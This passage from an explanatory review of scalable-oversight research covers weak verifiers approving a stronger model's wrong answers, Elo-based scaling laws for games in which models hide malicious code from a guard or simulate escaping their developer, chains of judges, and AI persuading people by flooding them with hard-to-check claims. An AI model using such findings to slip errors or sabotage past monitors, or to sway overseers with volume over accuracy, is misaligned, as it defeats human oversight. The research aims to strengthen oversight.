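Humanity's Last Exam seems to have put Haiku in this position. Haiku accepted 33% of Sonnet's wrong answers but only 23% of the right ones, so the answers it accepted were more likely to be wrong than those it rejected. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged what it partly understood and accepted what it couldn't assess at all. If the pair answered the same 513 questions as the strongest pair, the reversal is only just distinguishable from chance. The exam's answer key also contains many errors, but random errors would make a good verifier look less accurate without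 making it appear to favor wrong answers. At the least, Haiku's approval was useless on these questions, although it had been useful on easier ones.

Sedoc and colleagues call this failure a warning sign that can be detected without ground truth. But they detected it by comparing the accuracy of accepted and rejected answers, which requires an answer key. Without one, an evaluator would see only that Haiku accepted 31% of the answers.

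Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how fast oversight weakens as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They treated oversight as a contest between a model that tries to escape detection and a judge or guard that tries to stop it. They gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. A player rated 400 points below its opponent has a 1 in 11 chance of winning. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena scores.

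"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" studied four games: debate, a social deduction game called Mafia, hiding malicious code in a program, and a simulated attempt by an AI to escape from its developer. In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges with greater general ability did better. The strength of the debaters made no difference, which fits the idea that equally strong opponents cancel each other out. Khan and Kenton had instead found that stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy.

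One result of the malicious-code game goes against premise 2, the claim that stronger models' errors show fewer signs. More capable models were better at writing hidden code that worked, but a guard was no less likely to detect their working code than that of weaker models. However, these faults were deliberate and had to meet fixed conditions, and many were obvious to people, so they may not resemble the unintentional errors in a strong model's work.

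Engels and colleagues also examined a chain of judges, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Suppose the target is 800 points above the first judge in general ability, but the game favors judges enough to give them a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. Checking the target directly succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each check succeeds 76% of the time, and all four succeed 33% of the time. Without this advantage, the chain would be worse than a direct check. For a gap of 400 points, one check would succeed 9% of the time and two successive checks 6%.

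They then used the ratings from their four games to estimate how often the best possible chain would succeed against a model 400 points stronger. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for malicious code and 9.4% for the escape simulation. The debate estimate is not directly comparable with the others, because a judge who flips a coin wins half of all debates, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate would therefore give the judge almost no useful help across a 400-point gap. The predicted success rates fall as the gap widens.

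These numbers were extrapolated from straight lines fitted to models that are now old, and they were calculated as if each check in a chain fails independently, which would not be true of judges that share blind spots. The contests were also a harsher test than ordinary evaluation because they were deliberately adversarial, whereas a model that makes an honest mistake isn't trying to get it past the judge. Even so, the results don't support the hope that a chain of weak judges can oversee a model of any strength.

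### Models that argue better than people

All three aids expose a judge to arguments from a model that may be more persuasive than any person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive current models are, in which 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated their agreement again.

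The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by about 8 points, compared with about 14 for the AI systems. Forty-three of them then had eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They were still 4.1 points behind afterwards. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

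The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did only as well as the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

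The people being persuaded could hardly tell which claims were accurate. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of that persuader's claims that were false. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. If judges in a debate are no better at this, a debater won't be able to refute a false claim just by pointing it out, because the judge also has to see that the accusation is correct.

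An expert who grades an answer is in a better position than these participants. Policy proposals don't have a correct answer, and nobody asked the participants to check facts or paid them to find errors. They also heard only one side, whereas in a debate an opponent could reply just as quickly and at the same length. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a careful expert would accept a wrong answer.

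Limiting how much a model can write to a judge can make false claims easier to catch. Suppose an argument contains one false claim and the judge has time to look up six claims, chosen at random. If the argument makes 12 claims, the judge has a 50% chance of checking the false one, but with 37 claims the chance falls to 16%. A good critic or opponent can direct the judge to the right claim, but if it makes 37 accusations, the judge again has too many to check. A word limit can also be too short for the task, since a research proof can't fit into 54 words. Sedoc and colleagues used a format with a few separate claims and one challenge at a time, which limits what the judge has to check at each step without limiting how long the discussion can last.
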